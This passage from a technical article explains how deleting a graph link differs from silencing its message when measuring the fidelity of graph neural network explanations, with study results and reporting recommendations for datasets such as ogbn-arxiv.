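GIN meets these conditions because it adds up the messages. In the example, the sum would be 0.9 whether we deleted the links or silenced them. A GCN doesn't meet the conditions because its weights depend on how many links each node has. GATv2 doesn't either, because its attention weights add up to 1, so the remaining weights grow when we delete a link. A plain average fails the first condition because a silenced neighbor still counts in the denominator.

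Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible removal on a small graph, using untrained models. These are the largest differences they found between the two methods, measured in logits (raw class scores):

| Model | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| GIN | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with sums | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with averages | 0.410 |
| GCN | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | 0.715 |

#### Rankings built for one kind of removal

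An explainer may also have to remove or weaken links to decide which ones matter. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore built two versions of Integrated Gradients for links. One gradually weakens the link before the GNN calculates its weights, as in structural deletion, and the other weakens the message afterward. They scored each version's ranking of the links under both kinds of removal.

The experiment covered nine datasets. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the researchers trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each of four depths. They removed up to half the links in ranked order and recorded how much the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The score is the area under the curve of these drops, so a higher score means the removals lowered the logit more.

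The GIN results served as a check, and the two methods agreed to within 0.00001. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations had models good enough to test. In nine of the 11, each ranking scored higher under its own kind of removal. The table shows three of those nine and both exceptions:

| Dataset and model | Lead of the deletion ranking when links are deleted | Lead of the silencing ranking when messages are silenced |
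|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In both exceptions, the ranking built for silencing had the higher average score under both kinds of removal. So the match between explainer and test can determine which ranking scores higher, but other factors matter too. The researchers chose the datasets and the logit after discarding an earlier run but before seeing these results.

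The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. Each version scored higher under its own kind of removal in only four of 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings. Still, when the researchers kept a GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only the kind of removal, its score changed detectably in seven of the 11.

The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, weakens messages after the GNN has calculated their weights. Someone who uses it on a GCN and then measures fidelity by deleting links is judging the explanation with a different method from the one used to build it. A similar mismatch may partly explain GraphMASK's poor score on ogbn-arxiv.

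All nine datasets involve classifying whole graphs, so nobody knows how large the effect is on ogbn-arxiv, though its baseline GCN is one of the affected architectures. The effect could be smaller for papers with many neighbors, because deleting one link barely changes the weights of the others, but fidelity tests often delete most of a neighborhood at once.

### What to include in a fidelity report

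Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting four things: how the test removes a link, which output it measures, which class it tracks, and what counts as one unit of removal. The unit matters because GNNs treat an undirected link as two messages, one in each direction, so a test can remove one or both. When they removed both together, each ranking did best under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations instead of nine. The same choice arises on ogbn-arxiv because the baseline GNNs there ignore the direction of citations.

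*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) explains in a few sentences what each of its scores means. In its node-level tests, it replaces removed features with their averages in the training data, recalculates the weights of the remaining neighbors, and measures the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class. For a different version of its model, it removes contributions without recalculating the weights.

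A report on ogbn-arxiv could contain entries like these:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Class | The class predicted from the full graph, fixed before any removal |
| Output | The probability of that class |
| Unit | One citation, with both directions removed together |
| Removal | Link deleted and GCN weights recalculated |
| Altered graphs | Marked links removed; all other links removed; 50 random graphs that keep the marked links |
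| Summary | Average and largest absolute change over 300 test papers |
| Size | Ten links per paper, with the share of the computation graph |
| Baseline | Random selections of the same size |

The right kind of removal depends on the question. We should delete the link to find out what the GNN would predict if one paper had never cited the other, and silence the cited paper's message to find out whether the GNN used it. When neither question has priority, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting both results. With the altered graphs in the table, that would take 105 model runs per paper, or 31,500 for one explainer on 300 papers, 35 times as many as for ordinary fidelity.
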